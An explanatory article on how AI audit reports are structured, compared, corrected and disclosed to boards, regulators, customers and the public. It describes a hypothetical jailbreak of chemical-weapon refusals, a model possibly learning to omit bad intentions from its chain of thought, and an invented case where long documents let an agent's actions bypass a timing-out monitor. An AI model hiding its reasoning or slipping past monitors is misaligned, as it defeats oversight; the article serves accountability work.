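# Reporting and public disclosure of AI audit findings

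## What is an AI audit report, and why is its publication disputed?

An AI audit report records what an outside examiner found in an AI system, or in the company that built it, and how far the evidence supports the company's claims. Auditors write such reports about hiring tools, social media platforms and business software, and more recently about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors often see material that the company shows nobody else, such as internal test results, security arrangements and sometimes the inner workings of a model. The report therefore contains both information that outsiders want and information that could hurt someone if it became public. Auditors, companies and lawmakers disagree about how much of the report the public should see.

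### The basic terms

In an AI audit, someone other than the people responsible for an AI system or its developer examines it against stated claims or criteria and produces findings. The auditor is the person or firm that conducts the audit, and the auditee is the company whose systems or practices are examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how audits of frontier developers should work, uses a similar definition and divides auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or characterizing a system or organization, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it.

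A finding is a single conclusion of an audit, with the evidence for it and a judgment of how serious it is. Suppose a company promises that two people will approve every copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The auditor samples 20 copies, discovers that one person acted alone in three of them, and reports this as a serious finding. The audit opinion is the auditor's overall conclusion. It may be one of a few fixed classes, such as positive, positive with comments or negative, or a sentence, for example that the auditor shares the company's view that its models currently pose little risk.

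A fact is material if a reader who knew it might reach a different conclusion. The term comes from financial auditing and now appears in AI law. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to describe any "material deviations" from the state's rules for frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). What counts as material depends on the reader. The three unapproved copies would hardly change a parent's view of a chatbot, but they might lead an insurer to refuse cover against theft of the weights. Removing a material fact from a report can reverse a reader's conclusion, so only immaterial details can be cut without harming the reader.

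### Three documents that readers confuse

Much of what the public sees about the safety of frontier models comes from developers' reports on themselves, in which the company's own staff choose the questions, gather the evidence and write the text. One example is Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, one of the company documents that *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* draws on.

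An independent reviewer of such a report reads the company's argument, perhaps with some of the confidential material behind it, and judges whether the argument holds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The company still frames the question that the reviewer answers.

In an independent audit, the auditor decides what to test and collects its own evidence. The nearest current example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers what METR calls a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part.

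The distinction between a review and an audit is unclear. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", a scale of how much confidence an audit can give. At the low end, the auditor relies on information that the company supplies. At the top, which is not yet technically feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They also write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not exist yet. Whatever a document is called, it is therefore useful to ask who chose the questions and who controlled the evidence. Readers who mistake a company's self-assessment and a friendly outside comment for an audit will believe that an investigation took place when none did.

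Internal audit adds to the confusion. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes it as a function inside the company that reports directly to the board and complements external evaluation. Internal auditors may be independent of the managers they check, but they are employees, so outsiders have no more reason to trust their report than any other company document. The law firm Cooley points out in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that the frontier AI laws of California and New York and parts of the European Union's AI Act also generally rely on what developers write about themselves, and that Illinois has added independent verification to these self-reports.

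### Who reads a report, and to decide what

The company's board needs the most candid version of the audit report, including which team let a fault through, because it has to decide whether to release, restrict or hold back a model and what to spend on repairs. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and six AI companies, an independent committee of each company's board is supposed to receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

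A regulator has to decide whether the company broke a rule and whether to act. In Illinois the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A regulator needs more than an overall opinion for this, because a court will want the underlying evidence.

Business customers decide whether to buy a system and which tasks to trust it with. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that they need to know who performed the assessment, with what expertise, which safeguards the assessors examined and what they left out. Desai runs an audit firm and has an interest in more auditing, but the point about omissions is sound regardless, because a customer can easily mistake a clean report for an endorsement of the whole system when the main risks were outside its scope. If the system later does harm, the customer may also want the report as proof that it took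 reasonable care.

Insurers decide whether to cover a risk and at what price, and investors decide whether to invest. Some insurers have excluded AI-related harms from their policies altogether. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could supply the standardized, quantifiable risk data that underwriters lack. This data would have to be comparable across companies, which is more than a board needs to fix its own company's faults.

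Researchers need procedures and data to judge whether the auditor's method was sound and whether to build on the result. Members of the public decide whether to use a product and what to demand of their representatives. Few of them will read a test protocol, but they need some reason to believe the conclusion. How much detail readers want does not depend on how much companies trust them. Independent researchers want nearly as much technical detail as a developer's own engineers, though the developer may have no contract with them and no control over how they use it.

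### Reasons to withhold

Brundage and colleagues hold that openness alone cannot create well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can examine the secret material on everyone's behalf and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts. The argument for confidentiality is that companies would show auditors less if reports had to be published in full, which would defeat part of the purpose of an audit. It is plausible that companies would do this, but a company with something to hide would also make this argument.

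Hazardous detail is the most serious of the five usual reasons for withholding material. It is information that would help someone cause harm, such as a working attack on a model's safeguards or a dangerous laboratory method. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use their models to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In biology, publishing the test itself can be dangerous, because the questions and answer key may contain hazardous information.

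Security weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed are a narrower reason to withhold findings. If the auditor finds a way into the servers that hold a model's weights, publishing it before the company fixes the weakness would show thieves how to get in. After the fix, this reason mostly no longer applies.

Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to withhold audit findings, because an auditor may see how a company trains its models and divides its computing power, which rivals would pay to learn. But this reason can be applied very broadly, since someone could consider almost any detail of how a company works commercially sensitive, including details that would show its testing was inadequate.

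The personal data in a report comes from records of users' conversations and from staff interviews. Removing names usually doesn't weaken a finding, but it protects people less well in a safety team of six, where a quotation about pressure to sign off early may identify the speaker to every colleague.

Legal exposure differs from the other reasons for secrecy because it protects the company and hardly anyone else. A written finding that a developer had a known fault is useful to anyone suing it, and developers have reason to worry about lawsuits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball also notes that OpenAI faces a class action after an incident in which its AI breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts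 AI models. Whether a plaintiff could obtain an audit report and use it is a separate legal question.

The Illinois statute suggests which reasons for redaction lawmakers accept. Under the engrossed text published by the Illinois General Assembly, an earlier version of the bill than the one the governor signed, developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. That last ground can cover personal data where a privacy law applies. The text does not list fear of lawsuits or embarrassment as grounds for redaction.

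### Reasons to publish

Publication lets outsiders check the auditor's reasoning. Brundage and colleagues write that people can rarely tell from public information today exactly how someone ran an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld the bad results. Auditors make mistakes, and they have clients to please. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, finds reassurance in the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its fraud came out, because it shows that auditors stake their reputation on each signature. Brundage and colleagues treat Enron as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Both readings favor publication, because an auditor's reputation can keep it honest only if people can later compare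 what it signed with what happened.

Publication also puts pressure on the auditee to repair faults, though the evidence usually cited for this supports outside testing instead. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers corrected before releasing the models, and no public report was needed to bring about those corrections. The argument for publishing depends on faults that are expensive to repair and that a company would rather leave unrepaired.

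Buyers could also use published audit results to compare developers, provided the reports are similar enough. When outsiders cannot see the quality of safety work, a careless company can make the same promises as a careful one while spending less. Published results would let customers reward the more careful company.

Finally, publication lets other developers and auditors learn from an audit's findings. An auditor with several clients already applies lessons from one to the next, as far as its contracts allow. A published report also reaches companies that have never hired that auditor, including smaller developers whose models may have the same problems a year later.

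### When the best evidence is the danger

A hypothetical finding shows why these reasons do not simply balance out. A developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone make a nerve agent. The auditor finds that a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions gets past the refusal in 43 of 50 attempts, and two chemists judge 30 of the resulting answers accurate enough to be useful to a poisoner. The questions and answers are the most convincing evidence, because any reader with an account could try the questions and any competent chemist could assess the answers, but they are also what a poisoner would want.

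Removing details from the report makes its findings harder to check or use. Without the answers, the reader has to trust the judgment of two chemists. Without the questions, nobody outside can tell whether the weakness appears reliably or the auditor got lucky. Without the numbers, all that remains is a statement that the auditor found a serious weakness in the safeguards against chemical misuse, which is little help to a hospital group deciding whether to buy the system. If the developer replies that the answers contain nothing beyond a university textbook, no outsider can settle the dispute. An auditor who exaggerated would be just as hard to refute, because the company could clear itself only by publishing the answers. Fixing the model reduces only part of the danger of publishing. The questions stop working on that chatbot, but they may still work on a competitor's, and the answers are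 as dangerous as before.

Financial auditors seldom face this. The invoice that proves a false revenue figure may be confidential, but it teaches nobody how to kill.

### Who audits now, and under what obligation

Nonprofits such as METR examine frontier developers. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also do so and have tested models before release. Commercial assurance firms such as Schellman come from cybersecurity and privacy work. The accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC now jointly offer a SOC 2 examination, a standard check on a service provider's controls, together with technical tests of AI agents. Assessors repeat the technical tests every quarter.

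Most audits of frontier developers are voluntary. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that participation was concentrated among a few companies. They also found that most evaluators got no more access than an ordinary user and depended on the developer's goodwill for anything further. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit.

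Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The government announced no means of enforcement. Desai adds that the accord does not settle who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means. As Mascellino describes them, the accord's four layers of control send the auditors' reports only as far as a board committee and do not mention publishing them.

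Illinois is the first US state to require such audits. From January 1, 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must be audited every year, and they must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The equivalent laws in California and New York do not require audits, according to Latham & Watkins. In September 2026, California passed laws creating a framework for verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. These measures govern who may audit and do not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Fortune (2026) reports that the code of practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act asks developers of models with "systemic risks" to give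 external evaluators free access for testing, and some readers take that to imply a need for independent auditors.

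## What should an audit report contain, and can reports by different auditors be compared?

An auditor's conclusion is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the auditor examined, what counted as a pass and how much the company revealed. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a standard structure for audit reports, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The European Union already prescribes a format for audits of the largest online platforms, but in the first two rounds of reports, the shared format has mostly not led to comparable judgments.

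### The parts of a report, in order

A report starts with its scope: the systems, parts of the company and period that the auditor examined. In the earlier example, a developer promised two approvals for every copy of its model weights, and the auditor found an approval missing for three of 20 copies. If the auditor looked only at the company's own data center, the finding does not cover copies held by a cloud provider. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from a test of one component. An auditor of a frontier developer could easily make this error by examining only released models, since models used only internally can also cause harm.

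The report should then state the criteria, meaning the standard that the auditor applied. In the example, the criterion is the company's own promise. Using it favors companies that promise little, since a rival that had promised only a single approval would pass with the same 20 copies. A law or an industry standard avoids this problem if it is specific enough to test.

The report should then state what access the auditor had, including what it asked for and did not get. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is unusually exact about this. Anthropic had argued in its report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. It gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal team's review of it, sample data from earlier tests, and written and spoken answers to questions. METR also discloses that it interviewed only one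 employee to cross-check the company's written answers, and that it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, went into the newer model.

The methods section describes what the auditor did with that access. For the finding about model weights, it should say who picked the 20 copies, because a company that picks its own sample can pick clean ones. It should also include follow-up questions. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader told only that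 METR had used a questionnaire would not know that the first answer was unreliable.

The auditor also has to define severity grades for findings. METR grades an issue by its effect on the company's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion, a significant issue creates real uncertainty about some claim but does not change the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably affects the main conclusion. A security auditor might instead grade an issue by the harm it could cause. The two methods can give the same issue different grades. For example, an unlocked server room is a serious security fault, but it does not undermine a claim about what a model can do.

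An audit report should state the auditor's opinion and its level of assurance. Two auditors may both give a positive opinion, one after reading the company's approval policy and the other after checking the access logs, and readers can tell these opinions apart only by the level of assurance. The report should also have a section on limits that states what the auditor could have missed, such as copies that were never logged.

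Recommendations are more useful with deadlines, because readers can then tell whether the company is late in acting on them. METR recommended, among other things, that Anthropic document incidents more thoroughly and test its monitoring against models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, but it set no deadlines.

The auditee's reply comes after the recommendations. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Readers can check whether a company had undue influence only if they can see what changed between versions. An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic addressed many of its points and that some of the remaining issues are new, but an outsider cannot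 tell which of the earlier issues were removed or why.

Finally, the report should state when its conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors list the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For the finding about model weights, the assumptions might be that the company still uses the same storage system and approval tool. METR did something similar by limiting its agreement to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and later models within a scope that Anthropic had defined.

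### What existing formats standardize

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which standardize only how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. An auditor at that level can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor would assume even less. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, the highest level, so for now the scale can only distinguish audits that rely heavily on the company's word from those that rely on it somewhat less.

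The EU's Digital Services Act sets a format for the whole audit report. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to undergo an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026) presents these audits as an answer to the long-standing problem that outsiders could not verify what platforms disclosed about themselves. *Auditing Recommender Systems*, a 2023 paper on putting the act into practice, quotes the required contents. The report must identify the platform, the auditor and the period, summarize the main findings, list the third parties the auditor consulted, and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". With any opinion other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them.

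Delegated Regulation 2024/436 adds detailed rules for the audits. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which describes a draft of the regulation, auditors have to weigh three kinds of risk. In auditing, inherent risk is the chance that the platform breaches a duty, control risk is the chance that its own checks miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

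Auditors under the Digital Services Act reach a conclusion on each of a platform's duties and give an overall opinion. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), "positive" means that the platform complied, "positive with comments" usually means that it complied but the auditor recommends improvements, and "negative" means that it did not comply. Auditors can also issue a disclaimer of opinion when they cannot get enough evidence to decide.

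STREAM is a standard for reporting individual tests of dangerous capabilities, initially in chemistry and biology. Developers following it disclose what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result informed their decisions, so that outsiders can judge the test's rigor. An auditor could use STREAM for the methods section of a report, but it does not cover the auditor's opinion of the company.

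METR's format differs most from the European one, because METR rates an argument, while the platform auditors rate compliance with a duty. METR splits Anthropic's case into 16 claims and assesses them in three ways. Analytical rigor is whether the reasoning supports the claim. Adequacy of information is whether the company explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. Agreement is whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence in the report or elsewhere. For rigor and information, "sufficient" means that METR found at most minor issues, "non-critical" that it found at least one significant issue, and "critical" that it found an issue severe enough that it disagrees with the main conclusion. Six of the 16 claims show how the ratings combine.

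| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| Opus 4.1 falls within the scope of the report | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
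| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

The fifth claim is an example of how an issue affects a rating. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not carry out a complex plan without leaving signs of its motives. METR objected that a model might simply learn in training not to write such motives down, which takes no complex planning. METR graded this a significant issue of rigor, so it rated the claim's rigor "non-critical" and only mostly agreed with the claim. It still accepted the main conclusion, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's capabilities are limited. METR agreed fully with 14 of the 16 claims and rated nothing critical.

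Separate ratings were more useful in METR's next review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this source was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A European auditor would have to choose a single class for this result, and both "positive with comments" and "negative" would mislead some readers. METR also published its original review next to the updated one, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, so in this case readers can see what changed after the company replied.

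METR's format has weaknesses of its own. METR rated the risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary of its 2025 review and "very low" in the body, and Anthropic treats these as different ratings. Anthropic also has some say over the format, since its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a section on the contents of external reviews.

### One duty, several verdicts

The European reports allow a better test of comparability, because many auditors judged the same duties at about the same time. Platforms published 19 reports at the end of 2024 and 23 a year later. The overall opinions show little difference between platforms. In the second round, 19 platforms received a negative opinion, one received a positive opinion, one received "positive with comments", and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*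 (2026).

Even the number of negative opinions in the first round is uncertain. KPMG's percentages imply 16 negative opinions and two reports without an opinion, whereas Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports out of 19. The difference probably depends on whether a withheld opinion counts as negative.

Conclusions on individual duties vary more. KPMG's second-round percentages correspond to the following numbers of platforms. Some duties do not apply to every platform.

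| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, Article 16(5) | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Avoid manipulative design, Article 25(1) | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 7 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Reduce those risks, Article 35(1) | 7 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Offer recommendations without profiling, Article 38(1) | 17 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

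Some of this spread must reflect real differences between platforms, but the audits of X show that some of it comes from the auditors. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports on these duties. Four platforms that the European Commission was investigating, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, received disclaimers. The Commission was also investigating X, but X's auditor, FTI Consulting, still reached conclusions, some of them negative. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected these risks. No other platform received a negative conclusion on either article.

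The auditors were following different advice. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) records that EY audited Facebook and Instagram and that KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. Its stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Both motives are understandable, but the advice often leaves reports without the auditor's judgment on duties where a regulator already sees a possible problem.

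For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, another member of the coalition, and BDO withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation. X had refused to implement FTI's recommendations on Articles 34 and 35, so the negative conclusions cannot have disappeared because X followed that advice. KPMG also reports that BDO cited the number of investigations as grounds for a negative overall opinion on X, while the same circumstance led the auditors of Facebook and Instagram to give no overall opinion.

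### Why the template does not settle the judgment

The template lists the questions auditors must answer but often doesn't specify what a sufficient answer would be. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the platforms defined the benchmarks for many duties themselves, and the auditor KPMG found many of these benchmarks ambiguous or hard to audit. If one platform promises to answer complaints within a day and another within two weeks, both can pass. Deloitte, another auditor, also found that platforms interpreted terms differently. Some terms come from other laws. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* discusses the duty to let users label "commercial communications", a phrase from an older directive. The auditor has to decide how much influencer marketing the phrase covers.

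Auditors also disagree about how to treat a duty they cannot test. In the first round, the Commission had not yet published its list of out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, so nobody could fully test the duty concerning them. Zalando's auditor issued a disclaimer, some auditors left similar duties out of scope, and others gave a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as far as it could. Ranking platforms by their number of positive conclusions would therefore penalize Zalando for its auditor's caution.

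The evidence behind a conclusion varies as well. An auditor can test controls, which are the company's own procedures for catching mistakes, or test substantively by checking outcomes, for instance by sampling user complaints to see when they were answered. In the first round, auditors used substantive or mixed testing for 79.5% of duties, but KPMG found that second-round reports described their testing inconsistently. All the first-round reports except those on Wikimedia and X followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. FTI's report on X has 350 pages, and the BDO report that X (2025) published has 86.

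These differences also make trends hard to interpret. KPMG reports that negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the rounds and calls this steady improvement. But its percentages exclude withheld conclusions, so the negative share falls when an auditor withholds a conclusion where its predecessor gave a negative one, even if the platform changed nothing. The second round also included four platforms that were not in the first.

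Using the same auditor does not guarantee that reports can be compared across rounds. Wikipedia was the only platform with no negative conclusions in the first round and had the highest share of them in the second, although Albert found that only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Part of this change may come from how conclusions were counted, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law and KPMG's count applied it to every duty under that article.

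Readers can still compare two reports on a narrow duty if both auditors state the benchmark, the sample and the number of failures. "The platform answered 312 of 400 complaints within seven days" means the same thing whoever writes it, while the meaning of "positive with comments" depends on the auditor.

### The objection that templates invite box-ticking

Albert's main criticism is that, on the open-ended duties, auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. The law requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to conduct one, but they avoided taking their own view of what "critical" means, which they would have needed to say that a particular launch required an assessment. Albert argues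 that even an audit as critical as FTI's may entrench a checklist of documents and controls at the expense of real accountability. Companies can learn to produce the documents, and a full set of them is weak evidence that users are safer.

The results for Article 16(5) suggest that the template did not cause auditors' vagueness about systemic risk. Using the same template, auditors gave nine of 21 platforms a negative conclusion on this duty, where they could check whether a notice went out on time and told people how to appeal. They were vague about systemic risk because nobody had settled what an adequate assessment looks like, and they would have been just as vague in a free-form essay. The template also exposed the problem. Albert could show what X gained by changing auditors because both auditors had to address the same numbered duties.

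This defense is only partly convincing, because auditors under time pressure will tend to focus on the duties that are easiest to test, which may not be the ones that matter most. Brundage and colleagues, who share the worry about checkbox audits, propose standardizing the process while leaving auditors free to choose methods, define their own measures and widen the scope in response to what they find. This seems right for audits of frontier developers, where a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But it makes reports somewhat harder to compare, since two auditors who choose their own measures will produce different numbers.

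The auditee's reply can also become a formality. After the first round, X declined to act on FTI's recommendations about systemic risk, citing the open investigation, legal uncertainty and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X's reply to BDO's audit again goes through the duties one by one (X, 2025), and its entry on out-of-court disputes reads "Not applicable" because BDO had recommended no measures there.

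### Correcting a published finding

Readers who relied on the first version of a report need to know what was later corrected. Anthropic lists small corrections, with dates, at the front of the document. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system. That difference might matter to someone judging the monitoring. The list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model includes a correction to the findings of an outside assessor, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of Eleos's own report. A company's account of outside findings can become outdated, so readers should check the assessor's own report.

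In August 2026 Anthropic corrected a conclusion in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, which had rated the relevant risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. The company now assesses that its models posed a low risk at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) specifies that the change concerns non-novel weapons. Both the original rating and the correction are the company's assessments of itself, but an auditor who discovered a similar mistake would also have to correct a published conclusion.

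The cause was a gap that the February report had missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have caught, so Anthropic had to use another model to search the old conversations. That model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

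The correction gives the old rating, the new one, the cause and an estimate of the consequences, which is what a reader needs. Anthropic also concluded more broadly that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Expiry conditions would not have helped, because they deal with conclusions that were right and then went out of date, and the filters were already off when Anthropic published the February rating. The mistake was in the scope, because the company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

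The August report contains a second change from "very low" to "low", which is easy to confuse with the correction about weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its current rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations after recent cybersecurity incidents. That is a new judgment about a new period, and it does not mean that the February rating for misalignment was wrong. The correction about weapons also does not affect METR's agreement with a "very low" rating in the February report, because METR had examined only the section on automated research.

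## Who gets which version of the report?

Few readers of an audit see all of it. Under tiered disclosure, different groups receive more or less detailed versions of the same report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to boards, executives and some regulators, and a summary or redacted copy to outsiders.

The auditor or the company starts with the full report and works out what each group of readers has to decide and which facts they need to decide it. They then check each fact for a reason to withhold it, such as hazardous detail, trade secrets or personal data. Finally, someone should compare the short version with the full one. If a person who read both would feel misled by the short one, the cuts removed something material. The severity of a finding should stay the same in every version, because it does not depend on who reads the report.

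### One finding, four readers

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that sends emails, changes files and makes payments in its customers' software. The developer promises that a second model, the monitor, checks every action before it goes ahead. An auditor discovers that this is untrue. In the full report, which the board receives, the invented finding might read:

> This finding is serious. When the monitor takes longer than two seconds, the agent's action goes ahead unchecked. This happened in 212 of 4,000 sampled sessions (5.3%). The auditor caused it deliberately in 19 of 20 attempts, using the long documents in Annex C. Engineer A reported the fault in March. The head of product put off the repair until after the June release because delaying the release would have cost about $40 million in sales. On October 2 the company repaired the agent on its own servers, but customers who run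 the agent on theirs still have the fault. The board should halt new installations on customers' servers until an update is ready.

The regulator's version might read:

> This finding is serious. Since June the company has told customers that the monitor checks every action. In 212 of 4,000 sampled sessions, at least one action went ahead unchecked because the monitor took longer than two seconds. A senior manager had known of the fault since March. The company fixed the fault on its own servers on October 2, but it remains on customers' servers. Officials can examine the test documents at the auditor's office.

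The regulator's version leaves out the engineer because the label "Engineer A" would not hide anyone's identity in a small team. It also omits the sales figure, because it is commercially sensitive, and the advice to the board, because it is not addressed to the regulator. The test documents stay with the auditor, since every extra copy could leak. The regulator's version adds one sentence that is not in the board's version, about what the company told its customers, because a false promise to them might break the law even if a slow monitor does not. The sales figure could matter too, because it shows why the manager waited, and a regulator considering a penalty would have good reason to ask for the full report.

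A business customer needs to know what to do:

> This problem is serious. Since June, the agent has taken some actions without the promised check in about 5% of sampled sessions. Sessions with long documents are most at risk. The company repaired its own servers on October 2. If you run the agent on your own servers, a person should approve every payment and deletion until you install the update.

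This version leaves out the two-second limit, which would tell an attacker what to aim for. It keeps the mention of long documents, which also helps an attacker a little, because customers cannot protect themselves without it. It also omits the delay since March, which a customer doesn't need to know about to configure the agent but would want to know about before renewing the contract.

The public summary might then read:

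> The auditor found one serious fault in the monitoring of the company's agent. The company has repaired it on its own servers and is preparing an update for other customers.

Both sentences are true, and together they are misleading. A reader cannot tell that the company had promised a check on every action, or that a senior manager knew about the fault three months before the release. Neither fact would help an attacker or a competitor, and both are material to anyone deciding whether to believe the company's next promise. The failure rate is harmless too. A better summary would be only slightly longer:

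> The company promised that a monitor would check everything its agent did. The auditor found a serious fault. In about 5% of sampled sessions, some actions went ahead unchecked. A senior manager knew of the fault three months before the release. The company has fixed its own servers and is preparing an update for customers who run the agent themselves.

The first summary is shorter because its writer assumed the public should get less than customers do. The second leaves out only facts that someone had a specific reason to withhold.

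### What current rules give each reader

The European Union's Digital Services Act has the most developed tiers of disclosure. Under Article 42, a platform must send its audit report to the European Commission and its national regulator without undue delay, and publish it within three months of receiving it. The platform must also publish its own risk assessment and an account of what it did about the auditor's recommendations. The platform itself may remove confidential information from the public versions, along with anything that would create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. If it does, it must give the authorities the complete reports and its reasons for the removals. The act does not require the platform to publish those reasons, so public readers may not learn why material is missing.

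The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks write their own model report and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, signatories must also assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code places no direct obligations on outside assurance providers. In many cases it calls for outside evaluators to test models, but such a test is narrower than an audit of the company.

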